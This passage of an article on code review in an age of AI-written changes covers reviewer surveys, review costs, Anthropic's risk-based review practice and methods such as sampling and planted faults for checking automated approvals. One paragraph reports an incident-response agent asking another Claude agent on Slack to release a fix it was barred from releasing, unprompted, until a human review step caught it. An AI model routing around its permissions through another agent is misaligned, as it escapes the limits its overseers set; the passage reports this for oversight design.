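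Total review time can also rise even when each review is faster. If AI cuts each review from 30 minutes to 20 but the number of reviews rises from 10 a week to 20, the reviewer spends six hours and 40 minutes a week on reviews instead of five hours.

AI review creates some extra work. At least half the time, 28% of respondents found its comments difficult or slow to verify, 54% noticed that it had missed important problems, and 46% worried that relying on AI had made their own review insufficient. For most of the other problems, respondents had found strategies such as giving the agent project-specific instructions, but the study identified none that helped with overreliance.

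### What evidence do reviewers want?

If authors are to do more before review, it helps to know what reviewers find convincing. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries and published the results in October. Each respondent answered matching questions about code by people and code generated mostly by AI:

| Answer | Code by people | Code by AI |
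|---|---|---|
| Tests of the risky behaviour are usually what justifies approval | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Their own reasoning through the critical cases usually justifies approval | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| They would block a change if they could not verify part of it in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| They want a summary of what AI wrote and what a person edited | 11.7% | 35.6% |
| They want a statement from someone who can explain and maintain the change | 16.3% | 33.9% |

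Respondents were less willing to approve code on the strength of its tests when AI had written it, but more of them inspected or ran tests when reviewing it (65.0%, compared with 52.1% for people's code). That makes sense if the same agent wrote the code and the tests, as in the inactive-accounts example.

A trial run would have been better evidence. The agent could have listed the accounts its program would delete, with the latest activity of any kind on each. A reviewer would have seen that some accounts had been active minutes earlier, without needing to read the code or know the customers. The list would have had to include connections that do not count as logins, so a person should decide what it contains.

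The survey records what people think they do, and they may be less strict in practice. The 400 experienced reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* approved more of agents' work over time and commented less. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues with 385 developers. Labelling code as human-written or AI-written made no detectable difference to whether the developers accepted it, but they accepted more incorrect code when it was complex. Small, simple changes may therefore help reviewers more than a label showing that AI wrote the code.

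### Who bears the cost of review?

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 77.8% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. One complained that authors save ten minutes by using up an hour of the reviewer's time.

In response, 66.5% of reviewers now want AI-written changes to pass the automated checks before they start reading, 56.9% want a clear description, and 41.8% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. Only 13.4% leave AI-written changes until last. The most common reason for putting off or skipping a review was a vague, generic description written by AI, which 64.9% selected.

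Passing the automated checks was often not enough for respondents to accept a change without further explanation. For a change that reorganises code without altering what it does, 52.3% would probably accept a person's version without one, compared with 19.7% for an AI's. The true gap may be smaller, because the question about AI always came second and mentioned explanations by a person.

Some respondents proposed requiring different evidence for each type of change. An author changing a database might have to show how the change would run on a table of realistic size and how to undo it. Others wanted to limit how many AI-written pull requests one person could have open. Such rules move work back to the author, but they can also reduce the total. If two reviewers would each have spent 15 minutes on a trial run, having the author do it once in 20 minutes saves 10 minutes.

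A company can also pay for automated review. Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation gives an average cost of $15 to $25 and an average time of 20 minutes per review. A team with 1,000 pull requests a month would therefore pay $15,000 to $25,000 a month to have each one reviewed once. Repeating the review every time the author adds code would multiply that cost.

Suppose 2% of changes have a fault, and an agent's review costs $20 and finds half of all faults. The agent would find one fault per 100 reviews, at a cost of $2,000. If a person's careful review costs $30 and finds 60% of faults, each fault found would cost $2,500. But if the person reviews changes after the author has fixed the faults the agent found, only 1% are still faulty. Each further fault would then cost $5,000 to find, or more if the person and the agent tend to miss the same ones. Paying for both reviews would make sense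 for changes to the payment system, but not for changes to the layout of a help page.

### What people still review at Anthropic

When Anthropic introduced its review service, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* said that approving a change was "still a human call". Since then, the company has gradually let agents approve some of its changes without a person.

Clinton explains in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Anthropic groups its code by risk. Some codebases require strict human approval, while agents can approve changes to others. Fung describes in *Running an AI-native engineering org* how the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, divides the work. People review legal risks, security-sensitive code, the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts of a system, and product taste. Claude handles style, bugs and tests.

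In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu said that people on the team reviewed everything at first. They stopped reviewing changes to certain files by hand once the review agent was catching every issue in those changes. This process took more than six months. A named owner still reviews all critical changes to the core of the product. After an incident, the team adds the change that caused it to a set of test cases, which it uses to check that later versions of the review agent do not get worse.

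This is a sensible way to build trust, but "every issue" can only include issues that someone found. A fault that both the people and the agent missed would not have counted against the agent.

Clinton estimates that the automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website claude.ai.

Several agents, each with a narrow task, review every pull request. Clinton argues that they do not share biases or blind spots. That may be too optimistic, because three reviewers in Yang and colleagues' tests found only slightly more bugs than one. Narrow tasks might make the agents' errors less alike, but Clinton does not report how often they miss the same faults.

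Anthropic also found that an agent could ask another to do what it was not allowed to do itself. Its incident-response agent can read logs, write documents and post messages, but it cannot release a fix. After an upgrade to its underlying model, the agent asked another Claude agent on Slack, the company's messaging system, to release the fix, though nobody had told it to. A human review step caught the request. Separate accounts would have shown which agent did what but would not have prevented the request. Clinton concludes that whoever sets an agent's limits must consider which other agents it can reach.

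### Sampling, planted faults, audits and rotation

A team that approves changes automatically needs a way to find out which faults it misses. Anthropic uses sampling and planted faults. A team could also audit long runs of approvals or rotate reviewers, but the results from Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic do not cover either method.

**Sampling.** Anthropic logs every automated approval with its reasons, and people check a sample weighted towards riskier changes. Clinton does not report how many faults these checks have found. A purely random sample would give a rough estimate of how common faults are among all approved changes. If careful readers find three faulty changes in a random 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%. Reading those 100 changes would take 25 hours at 15 minutes each. A weighted sample can give the same kind of estimate if the team corrects for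 the weights, for example by counting a fault one-tenth as much if its change was ten times as likely to be sampled.

A team can plant known faults in some changes and count how many its reviewers catch. If they catch 12 of 20 planted faults and find six real ones in the same weeks, their catch rate is 60%, so there were probably about ten real faults and about four got through. The estimate is reliable only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones. A reversed minus sign is usually much easier to spot than a wrong definition of inactivity.

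Hejderup and Gousios used planted faults to measure how well tests work. Anthropic's security staff try to get malicious changes past new AI reviewers, which at first can only post comments for a person to approve. Clinton does not report how many of these changes the reviewers caught.

Planted faults might also keep human reviewers alert, much as less consistent automation did for participants in the aircraft experiments. That effect may not hold for code review, and a team would have to make sure it removed every planted fault before the merge.

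**Audits of long approval runs.** When a reviewer has approved a long series of changes without objection, a company could reread those changes. The audit has to look at the changes themselves because a careful reviewer can also produce a long run of approvals. If 97% of changes deserve approval, a careful reviewer has a 22% chance of approving 50 in a row. If only 90% do, the chance is 0.5%.

Suppose 5% of changes are faulty when they reach the reviewer. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of the faults leaves about 1% of the approved changes faulty, and one who skims and catches 20% leaves about 4%. An auditor who rereads 30 approved changes and spots every fault has a 26% chance of finding at least one in the careful reviewer's work and a 71% chance in the skimmer's. One audit would often fail to distinguish between them, so it would be unfair to judge a reviewer on a single result.

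**Rotation.** Moving reviewers between projects might stop them from getting too used to one agent's work, but they would also lose their knowledge of the code. Developers in the Microsoft survey rated concentrating on a smaller part of the codebase, which is nearly the opposite of rotation, among the most helpful ways to manage their attention. An engineer who has looked after the service for a long time is also the most likely to remember customers who never log in.

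Rotation would not reduce anyone's workload either, and the research on complacency found that competing tasks were a major cause of it. A team could instead keep its regular reviewers and occasionally ask someone from another project to reread a change those reviewers had approved. The team would keep the regular reviewers' knowledge and have someone new check some of the work.

### An example: dividing ten hours of review

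The typical developer in the Microsoft survey spent six to ten hours a week on review. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week to check 400 changes that software has approved but not yet merged. Each careful reading takes 15 minutes, so the reviewer has time for 40.

Twenty of the 400 changes are faulty. A risk score ranks the changes, and the riskiest 40 contain 12 of the faulty ones, as in Meta's illustration. The other 360 contain eight, a fault rate of 2.2%. The reviewer catches 80% of the faults in the changes they read.

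Reviewers can spend their time on the 40 riskiest changes, on a random sample of the other 360, or on some of each. Suppose the agents take on a new kind of job whose faults the risk score does not detect, and the share of the 360 low-risk changes that are faulty rises to 10%.

| Hours on risky changes | Hours on random low-risk changes | Faults caught per week before the new job | Low-risk faults found in four weeks before the new job | Low-risk faults found in four weeks after it |
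|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 7.8 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 6.4 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 12.8 |

Spending all ten hours on risky changes catches the most faults as long as the score identifies those changes correctly. But the reviewer would learn nothing about the low-risk changes, which now contain 36 faults a week instead of eight.

With two hours of random readings, the team could investigate whenever it found at least two faults in four weeks. That rule would give it a 74% chance of noticing the new problem in the first four weeks, and an 11% chance of a false alarm in any four-week period when nothing had changed.

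Spending those two hours on random readings means missing about 1.8 more faults a week, or 23 over a three-month quarter. The new job adds 28 faults a week. If a problem like this occurs once a quarter, the random readings are worthwhile as long as they help the team fix it at least one week sooner. If it occurs once in several years, or the extra faults are trivial, two hours may be too much.

The team can also vary the split. The score's past record is least informative just after the team changes its agents' model or gives them a new type of work, so it could spend five hours on random readings for the first few weeks. It could go back to two hours if the low-risk changes still look sound.
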